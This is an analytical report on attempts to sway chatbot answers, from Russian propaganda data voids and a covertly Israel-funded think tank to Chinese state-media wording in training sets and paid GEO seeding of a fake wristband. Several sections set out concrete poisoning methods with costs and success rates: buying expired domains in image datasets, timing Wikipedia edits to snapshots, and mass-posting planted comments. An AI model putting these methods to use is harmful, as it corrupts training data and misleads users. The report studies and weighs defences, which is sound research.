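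"Repeated" covers a wide range of answers. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, which GDI says it had not. Mistral answered that it had, citing the Russian defence ministry without any warning. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Both answers count towards the 70%, although Claude's is about as good as an answer can be when nobody else has written about the village.

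Mistral was also inconsistent, giving four different kinds of answer when GDI asked it the Volnoye question eight times. These ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to reporting one as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, so a few unusual topics could have changed the overall figure considerably.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | What counted | Result |
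|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 English prompts, 416 answers | Confirming the false claim; citing a Pravda site | 5% confirmed, 8% cited |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Data-void topics, 128 relevant answers per model | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

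### Why the rates are so far apart

Differences in scoring explain a large part of the gap. GDI found that, among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. The 20% and 34% are the figures to compare with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The difference is still considerable, but much smaller than the headlines suggest.

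The choice of topics also affects the results. GDI asked only about data voids. In the Alyukov study, ten of the 13 prompts were narrow or obscure, and the other three were about famous falsehoods that any chatbot could find debunked. Removing those three wouldn't make the two studies' results match, because even if all 21 bad answers came from the ten narrow prompts, the rate would be only 6.6%.

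The five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard are more revealing. They produced 160 answers, and even if all 21 bad answers had come from them, the rate would be 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%. Part of the gap could come from NewsGuard's scoring or from the other chatbots and stories it tested. NewsGuard's report may also have helped to debunk the stories. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about seven weeks after the report, when a chatbot searching for one of these stories could also find articles explaining that it was false.

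Results also varied by chatbot. Gemini confirmed the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, producing 14 of the 21 bad answers. GDI tested newer models, and at least some of its questions concerned very recent events, such as a claim from July 2026 about a village, so there had been less time for anyone to refute the claims.

None of these rates tells us how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. Let $v$ be the share of questions that fall into a data void, $r_v$ the share of answers to those questions that repeat a false claim, and $r_0$ the same share for all other questions. The overall rate is

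$$R = v\,r_v + (1-v)\,r_0$$

GDI tested only data voids, so $v$, the share of questions that fall into one, was 1. If one real question in a thousand fell into a data void, and chatbots never repeated false claims elsewhere, a 70% rate in the voids would mean that 7 answers in 10,000 repeated a false claim. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real value of $v$, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate data on what people ask.

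A low average could still hide a serious problem. When someone living near the front line asks who controls the next village, partisan sites may be the only ones that cover that.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues compare two explanations for why chatbots repeat Kremlin stories. The grooming explanation is that Russian actors flooded the web with content to influence the chatbots. The data-void explanation is that the chatbots can't find anything better on the subject.

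The researchers reasoned that successful grooming should produce references to Pravda sites in answers to many kinds of question. But all 34 references came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from their own. The three broad prompts, about claims that reputable outlets had covered, produced none.

VIGINUM had seen the same pattern in Google's search results in 2023, with no chatbot involved. The French site didn't appear among the first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine". But it came first when analysts searched for "leader palestine syndicate" that October, apparently because there was a data void for that query. At least some of the apparent weakness of chatbots therefore comes from search engines. Chatbots may also mistake copies of a story on dozens of related sites for independent confirmation.

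The data-void explanation is convincing for the citations, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best in data voids, and flooding the web with obscure stories is one way to create them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but argue that a deliberate attempt should concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a fair argument against precise targeting, but it is less persuasive if the operator publishes everything because doing so costs almost nothing and some of it is bound to fall in a data void.

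Citations are also a poor test of whether a model learned anything from the network, because a model that picked up a falsehood in training could repeat it without a link. In the Alyukov study, only four of the 21 bad answers relied on a Pravda link. Gemini gave most of the bad answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which seldom endorsed the claims. The other 17 bad answers must have come from other websites, from training, or from the model making something up. The researchers doubt that the models made the claims up, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses. They didn't test whether training was responsible.

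Even when a chatbot searches the web, counting the links in its answers can miss some of its sources. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so GDI's reviewers had to infer the sources from the text of the answers.

#### What happened when GDI removed the sites

GDI also tested directly whether the sites were responsible by giving Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and comparing 34 matched answers with and without it. The listed sites appeared in 30 of the 34 sets of search results without the list and in one with it. But the answers agreed with the claim about as often in both conditions, in 10 of 34 cases in one and 13 in the other.

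GDI says these numbers are too small to show a difference, and they are certainly too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, if the listed sites had been the main reason Claude agreed with the claims, removing almost all of them should have had a visible effect. Other pages may have carried the same claims. The Russian defence ministry's statements, for example, can reach a chatbot through any site that reports them.

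This result is awkward for GDI, which proposes exclusion lists as a partial solution and already compiles them for the advertising industry. Whoever maintains a list also has to keep up with operators who can cheaply register new addresses, as Pravda's did on a large scale. Alyukov and colleagues favour filling the voids instead, with better journalism and with warnings when a search finds few reliable pages. That would also help with false claims unrelated to Russia, but journalists can't investigate every invented local story.

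None of the three audits was set up to compare each chatbot's answers with web search on and off, which would help separate what the chatbot fetched from what it had learned in training.

### The Hanover Institute

On 14 August 2026 Politico reported that a supposed American research organisation, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, was publishing pro-Israel material apparently intended for chatbots. The AI Incident Database lists the story as *Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions*. The institute apparently isn't registered as a legal entity anywhere, and the Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) found no address, named staff or bylines.

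In this case there are public records. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 U.S. law, requires people who work for foreign governments to disclose it. A New York company called Piro registered on 2 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) lists its client as Havas Media Germany, part of an international advertising group, on behalf of Israel's Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. On 7 August, a week before Politico's story, Piro filed a page from the site itself, Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026). That filing connects the site directly with the Israeli government. Piro had made about 60 such filings by 4 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice register.

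A notice at the foot of each page on the site now says that Piro distributes the material for Havas and LaPam. The site's funding page originally said that the institute had no outside funding. After the first press reports, someone added that this "was true when it was written".

#### What the money was for

Several accounts overstate the money linked to the site. Responsible Statecraft, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, wrote that Piro had received $900,000 from the Israeli government for its work. The registration includes a work order for that amount, dated 30 April, but the order is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and doesn't mention the Hanover Institute or AI. Its largest item is $400,000 for video production, including actors, locations and camera equipment. Piro also declared that it hadn't yet received any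 money.

A separate order for $100,000 fits the site better. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* quotes its purpose as producing "factual, source-supported informational materials" to educate the American public about Israel. Even this order doesn't name the institute, as Diario TI's *Un sitio financiado por Israel buscó influir en las respuestas* points out, so the institute's cost isn't known.

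#### Signs that chatbots were the audience

The Guardian counted 124 reports published between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words. About 354,000 of those words appeared in two days. That would have taken nearly 90 writers producing 2,000 words a day each, so software almost certainly wrote much of the text. All but one of the headlines began with the sort of question people type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

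The site also had an llms.txt file, which describes a website's contents for AI systems. The first version was the standard file of Res, a company that sells generative engine optimization. The founder of Res had registered as a subcontractor to Piro in July. Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization and promises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

This is much better evidence of intent than any published about the Pravda network, although Piro's registration doesn't list influencing chatbots as a purpose of its work for Israel. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said Israel had hired the company to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. The Israeli foreign ministry has denied conducting "influence operations" in the United States.

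Clock Tower X, another Havas subcontractor, belongs to Brad Parscale, who once managed a presidential campaign for Donald Trump. According to the Guardian, its contract calls for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* that he was using websites to influence chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and said that he had disclosed this in his filings.

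#### Framing that a fact-check would miss

The Hanover reports rely more on how they present the evidence than on invented events. The Guardian found 20 that follow human rights groups' accusations of genocide or apartheid against Israel with a stock statement that no court has reached a verdict. In 55 reports, casualty or aid figures carry the caveat that their source is "a party to the events", even when the source is Israel. One study of antisemitic comments on European media's Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 reports, including ones about land registration and the death toll in Gaza.

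An audit like NewsGuard's would not detect much of this. It checks whether a chatbot repeats a false story, but a chatbot can accurately say that no court has ruled and still leave a one-sided impression. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the chatbot's answers before and after the site appeared, with and without the site in its search results. They would also need to agree on what a balanced answer looks like, which would be difficult on this subject.

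#### Did the sites change any answers?

Politico's reporters found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute in answers to neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to the extract in Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*. Novara ran similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none of them used the institute as a source. (Novara attributes the earlier tests to Piro, which would make them a contractor's claim about its own product. It apparently misread "PI", the abbreviation for Politico's influence newsletter.)

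These results may be compatible, because search results change from day to day and chatbots can answer the same question differently, as Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye show. Politico's test is good evidence that the pages reached at least two chatbots soon after publication, but it doesn't show that the answers would have been different without those pages.

The evidence that Parscale's sites affected chatbot answers is weaker. *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (Axios, 2026) reports that his team said popular AI systems were using information from the sites but wouldn't publish any data. When Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. One search proves little, but the team also has a reason to claim success because it has a large contract to justify.

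Press coverage may have limited the Hanover site's influence more than any filter did. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from the institute, the chatbot linked to four of its reports but also warned of a controversy over who was funding it and linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting. Until mid-August, the only pages about the Hanover Institute were presumably its own and Piro's filings. Within days, journalists had published their own coverage. But the Guardian's question named the institute. Someone who asks about Gaza in general and gets a sentence based on one of its reports may never see the name, let alone the notice at the foot of the page.

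Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who investigated the Hanover site, considers training data a more serious target than live search because a model doesn't cite what it has learned. But the tests of the site concern pages that chatbots had fetched, and the site was far too new for Politico's citations to have come from training data.

### How close these cases come to a backdoor

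The clearest effects, Copilot's links to Pravda sites and the links to the Hanover Institute, came from retrieval. None of the audits or newspaper tests shows that a model's parameters changed.

There is no specific trigger either. A question about an obscure village gets chatbots to repeat the planted text because few other people have written about the village, and it stops working once they do. Someone could invent a name, publish pages about it and wait for chatbots to repeat them, much as pranksters made Google return a politician's page for a phrase nobody else used. The name would be something like a trigger, but it would retrieve a page rather than activate a learned behaviour.

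The chatbots mostly behaved normally on other questions. Alyukov and colleagues found no references to Pravda in answers about widely debunked claims. The publishers can't use the effect at will in a way that helps them, because they depend on other people asking the right question and on the chatbot selecting their page and leaving out the warning.

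## Whether planted text reaches the training data, 2023 to 2026

If planted text changed a model's parameters, its influence could last as long as the model, even after the page disappeared. But a page has to get through several steps before a model can be trained on it.

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, must first copy the page containing the planted text. Common Crawl's crawler collects roughly 2 billion pages for each monthly release, according to DFRLab. Developers then extract the readable text, removing menus and other clutter, and filter out duplicates, text in unwanted languages and pages that look like junk. Only the remaining text goes into training, and later training may weaken whatever the model learned from it.

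### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider would do it and found two methods that didn't depend on luck.

One method exploited expired domain names in the image collections that developers share. LAION-400M, for example, consisted of 408 million web addresses with captions, and anyone who wanted the pictures had to download them from the original sites. If the owner of one of those sites let its domain name expire, a stranger could buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the collection, or about 41,000 images. Another collection, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release, because compiling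 the list had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and recorded who requested the missing images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They served no images, and instead tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so the researchers chose to replace images whose captions already suited the attack.

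Carlini and colleagues also looked for earlier attacks of this kind by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in an older collection, where the new owner was only showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. However, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed for various reasons, and the team inspected only a few thousand of the affected domains. The result is decent evidence against a large attack, but the team could easily have missed one that used 1,000 images.

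The other method targeted Wikipedia. Developers usually download the regular snapshots that Wikipedia provides of the whole encyclopedia, so they don't need to crawl the site. In 2022, Wikipedia's software made snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict to the minute when the software would copy a given article, and insert a false sentence just beforehand. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the false sentence would remain in the snapshot.

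These weaknesses had fairly simple remedies. Publishers of image lists can include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks, although they also reject images that their owners have only resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for volunteers to correct them. Neither remedy helps much with text from the rest of the web, where an attacker can leave a page up permanently.

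### What Common Crawl collected from propaganda sites

In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from several influence operations. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The operators make collection easy by providing a sitemap, a machine-readable directory of the site's pages. The site itself was growing much faster than the archived part.

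Even if all 40,000 pages had been in one monthly release, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. But their share of the text on a particular subject matters more, as with Nightshade, and a model's training data may include only a handful of pages about one Ukrainian village. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects of interest to Russia. The audit found the articles in Common Crawl but did not show that they had entered a training set.

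#### Asking a model to finish the article

To check whether a model had learned any propaganda, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that had not been trained to hold conversations. The researchers typed the opening sentence of an article and let the model continue. A long continuation that matches the original almost word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

This test could reveal little about Pravda, because Llama's training data stopped in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The test used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost verbatim.

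Llama's training data therefore almost certainly included the text, though possibly from another site that had copied it. But RT writes for human readers, so the result isn't evidence of a campaign aimed at language models. Llama's ability to recite the article also doesn't show that it would present its claims as true, and DFRLab doesn't report what Llama said when someone asked about the laboratories directly.

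Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of the site's content. It concluded that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in the training data. The conclusion is correct, but this result is weak evidence for it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorising them.

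The Chinese sites in the audit belong to Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other labels. They failed because they load each article with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved pages with no article in them. It did save the text of press releases on the same domains. Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, about a documentary on the Iraq War, as well as phone numbers from other announcements. Since companies send press releases to many sites at once, Llama may have learned these from other sites.

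#### What 250 documents can and can't do

DFRLab introduced the audit by saying that as few as 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of even very large, highly capable models, and that complete retraining is the only cure. This misdescribes the study by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor in fairly small models but didn't teach them any false claims. Unlike a made-up trigger, a false story about laboratories has to compete with everything else in the training data on the subject. Full retraining may not be necessary either, since further training almost eliminated one of the team's backdoors.

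### Chinese state media in commercial models

Much better evidence that government text influences commercial chatbots comes from China. It involves articles that the government apparently wrote for newspaper readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) combines six studies to make this case.

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, gives newspapers scripts to print. Researchers collected 530,694 articles based on such scripts, published between 2012 and 2022, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked the weakest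 matches and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

Of the 189,486,611 documents in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, 3.1 million, or 1.64%, matched official wording. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web, where a list of official addresses wouldn't catch it.

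The most widely quotable result is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Wikipedia. Both figures are shares of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, and the comparison is

$$\frac{1.64\%}{0.0402\%} \approx 41$$

But the two shares are not directly comparable, because the 1.64% includes any document that repeats a substantial amount of official wording, wherever it appeared, while the 0.0402% includes only pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers made a fairer comparison by searching for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

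#### From the training set to the answers

Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models with a shorter version of DFRLab's method. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

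The team then tested how such articles affect a model. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued training one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same English instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions.

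When asked in Chinese about China, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction. The team also asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

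This experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, because the three versions differed only in the text they were trained on. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text and was trained on the articles last, when new material tends to override old. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

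The researchers compared the commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model judged answers to a different set of questions about China, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o. Questions from real users gave similar results.

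#### Thirty-seven countries

If media control causes the difference, the same difference should appear elsewhere. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that local media would supply much of the text in that language. They put 4,941 questions about those countries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models, in both English and the national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical.

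A correlation across countries could have other causes. People who live under a repressive government may praise it in their own posts out of fear or conviction, and developers may train models less carefully in smaller languages. But the pattern disappeared when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which ruled out the possibility that some languages just produce more flattering answers. The team also repeated the main tests on the newest models at the time of publication.

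The researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them. This seems right for China, where they found the articles in a public training set, found traces of them in commercial models, and showed that they can produce the slant. It is still unknown how much of the slant in commercial models the articles caused.

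#### Influence without a campaign

A government can shape what models learn about it without targeting them. It pays for a large amount of news, gives it away free, and makes many outlets use the same phrases, which helps a model memorise them. Censors remove much of the criticism that would otherwise compete with this coverage. Independent newspapers need subscribers, so they often put their articles behind a paywall, and some have sued AI companies to keep their work out of training sets.

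Waight and colleagues describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional", so by their description it isn't poisoning. They worry that governments will now exert this influence deliberately.

### The odds for a planted comment

Most attackers don't control a country's newspapers, but many websites let strangers post comments under an article. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

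$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

They estimated the three probabilities as follows:

1. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages that they sampled from Common Crawl.
2. A standard text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted.
3. The filters behind Dolma 3, a recent open training set, kept 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments. Simple rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8%, an English-language test kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest.

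The result is $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055$, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about $250 / 0.0013$, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily post.

#### Why the real number is probably higher

To avoid harming real websites, the team simulated the injection by replacing existing comments in saved copies of pages with its own. The original comments had already passed each site's moderators and spam filters, which might well have stopped a program that posted the same message thousands of times. The researchers also showed that automated commenting worked on their own test installation of WordPress, the most common platform, but with default settings that allowed anonymous posting.

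In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comment systems had a form that a stranger could use without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to search more than 800,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Common Crawl chooses each month's addresses partly at random from a larger database, so it may not return to a page while the comment is still there.

The target of 250 also comes from a study of a different kind of document. The documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues inserted fluent questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 of these shorter texts would plant a backdoor.

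Gibberish may also be less likely to reach the training data. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes most of what an attacker needs for a SUDO-style backdoor.

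The team points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). That comparison makes sense only for an attacker who tries to comment on every page in Common Crawl.

Advertisements were useless for getting planted text into training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because they load through JavaScript, as Glassbridge's articles do. Even a crawler that runs JavaScript usually gets a frame whose contents it can't read.

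### What survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether planted comments would affect them. The comments favoured one rival over another, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data in which poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, then instruction-tuned them on data without poison. To measure the effect, they checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to an answer praising the attacker's choice or to an otherwise identical answer praising the rival.

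An unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. With 0.001% of the training data poisoned, this rose to 63.7%. The table gives the increases for the smallest and largest models.

| Model size | Poison | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
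| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Pretraining on the comments clearly changed the models, but instruction tuning undid most of the change, especially in the larger ones. With only 20 unseen questions for each pair of companies, an increase of two or three points may be due to chance. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model was 0.3 points below its unpoisoned counterpart.

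The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its smallest dose of poison, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens. If a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, that is roughly 10,000 surviving comments. At the rates in HALFLIFE, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive. The effect of this dose nearly vanished after instruction tuning. A smaller dose might also have worked, but the team didn't try one.

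The slant in Waight and colleagues' experiment did survive instruction tuning. Their models were trained on thousands of full-length articles rather than short comments, immediately before the tuning. The different results suggest that a government that controls the press has a much better chance of slanting a model than someone with a program that posts comments. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

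### Filtering propaganda out

Developers can also remove propaganda before training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. They excluded blacklisted domains, including the Pravda network's. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort it into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

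Their reasoning resembles the explanation for the Chinese results. Russian law punishes people who publicly oppose the war, so most Russian text about it gives only one side, regardless of publisher. But deleting whole topics also deletes what Russian exiles and independent journalists have written about them. The team admits that it may have lost social and cultural nuances. It also hasn't tested the finished model for political bias or trained an unfiltered one for comparison, so it is unknown whether the filtering changed any answers.

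A blocklist of domains would not be enough on its own. For *SWARM* (2026), researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute, Oxford and Bern labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites also published such material. The best language model they tried did better, scoring 0.73 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of propaganda found with the share of flagged results that are propaganda. Smaller models often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it. A developer who relied on them would discard many of the articles that debunk the propaganda, and could create a data void in the training set.

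### How close these cases come to a backdoor

Parameters changed in all the training experiments, and Llama's near-perfect copy of the RT article shows that its parameters changed too. In a narrow sense, that copy also passes the other three tests. The article's opening sentence works as a trigger, the model behaves normally without it, and anyone who knows the sentence can use it. But the trigger only produces an article they could already read, and any text that appears often enough in the training data can have the same effect.

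The slant towards governments has no specific trigger. It appears when people ask about a country's politics in a certain language, which millions do for their own reasons. The planted comments about Boeing and Pfizer also affected a subject and had no specific trigger. Carlini and colleagues came somewhat closer to a triggered attack, since their attacker could choose one picture in advance and show it to the model at any time. However, only their own test model had learned from the poison.

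## Paid seeding for products and candidates, 2024 to 2026

A company launching a product, or a candidate six weeks from an election, can't wait for planted text to reach the next model's training data. Chatbots that search the web are a much faster target because they can repeat a page within hours of its publication. Some firms sell this kind of seeding as a service, but the best evidence that it works comes from reporters who tried it on invented subjects, not from the firms' customers.

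### How a new page gets into an answer

A planted page has to get through four stages:

1. The chatbot turns the user's question into one or more search queries. The search engine can return the page only if its crawler has already visited it, which may take hours on a site that the crawler checks often.
2. The search engine ranks the matching pages, and the chatbot usually takes only those near the top.
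3. Software puts text from these pages in front of the model, together with the question. The model may get a whole page or just the snippet of about 25 words that appears under a search result.
4. The model writes an answer based on that text, often with links.

A model can use a web page that nobody has checked for accuracy. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited by the Chinese business publication Caixin Global, says a model can't reliably recognise a genuine source or tell whether sites that agree reflect a real consensus. Someone can therefore make a claim look like an established fact by posting it from many accounts.

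False answers can also appear without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) attributes the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

### Where optimisation becomes deception

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, includes a lot of harmless work. Zhang and colleagues credit Aggarwal and others with the first formal study of it, published in 2024. The study found that statistics, quotations, citations and an authoritative tone can affect whether a page appears in a chatbot's answer. A manufacturer that clearly states its product's battery life on its website is doing GEO, and shoppers benefit.

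Political campaigns can do the same. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study's recommendation that campaigns explain their candidates' positions more clearly online. Chatbots in the study mostly cited news coverage but also relied on explainers from party platforms and campaign websites.

GEO becomes deceptive when the publisher invents the facts or hides who is behind them. In NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, thought it made sense for campaigns to tailor their message to chatbots but considered it deceptive to pose as a news outlet. A disguised site is harder to detect than an invented fact because every sentence on it may be true.

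### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every year on 15 March, China's state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), devotes an evening programme to companies that cheat consumers. In 2026 it included a demonstration of what the Chinese press calls "AI poisoning". China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes how it worked:

1. At CCTV's request, someone from the GEO industry invented a wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life.
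2. He bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which was openly on sale on a Chinese shopping site.
3. He used it to write and distribute promotional articles, including reviews by customers and experts who didn't exist. Caixin Global puts the number at more than ten.
4. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband. Three days later, several did.

The accounts disagree about how quickly chatbots began recommending the wristband. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), an article in China Daily, reports that two mainstream models recommended it within hours, while Caixin reports that two models ranked it highly within days. The delay was probably hours for one chatbot and up to three days for the others.

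Apart from the timing, this is strong evidence, because the wristband existed only in the planted articles. A chatbot that praised its quantum sensors must have taken the claim from those articles or from a page that repeated them. Researchers can rarely trace an answer to a planted text so clearly.

The chatbots also recommended Apollo-9 in reply to fairly general questions. One did so when users asked for smart wristbands to buy, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Many real pages cover smart wristbands, so the planted articles weren't simply filling a data void, unlike the Pravda network's stories about obscure villages. But the reports omit the exact questions and how often the chatbots left Apollo-9 out, so the success rate is unknown.

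A personal blog by aritang reports that a video creator successfully repeated the trick the next day with a different fake product. The blog adds that chatbots now correctly identify Apollo-9 as the fake from the programme, because news coverage has become the main source on it. Journalists had much the same effect on ChatGPT's answers about the Hanover Institute, but few fake products get that much attention.

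#### Prices and promises

GEO software costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,800) for three months, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site cited by China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and could guarantee a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. Another seller, identified only as Li, said that all businesses hoped others wouldn't engage in AI poisoning, "even as they themselves do it".

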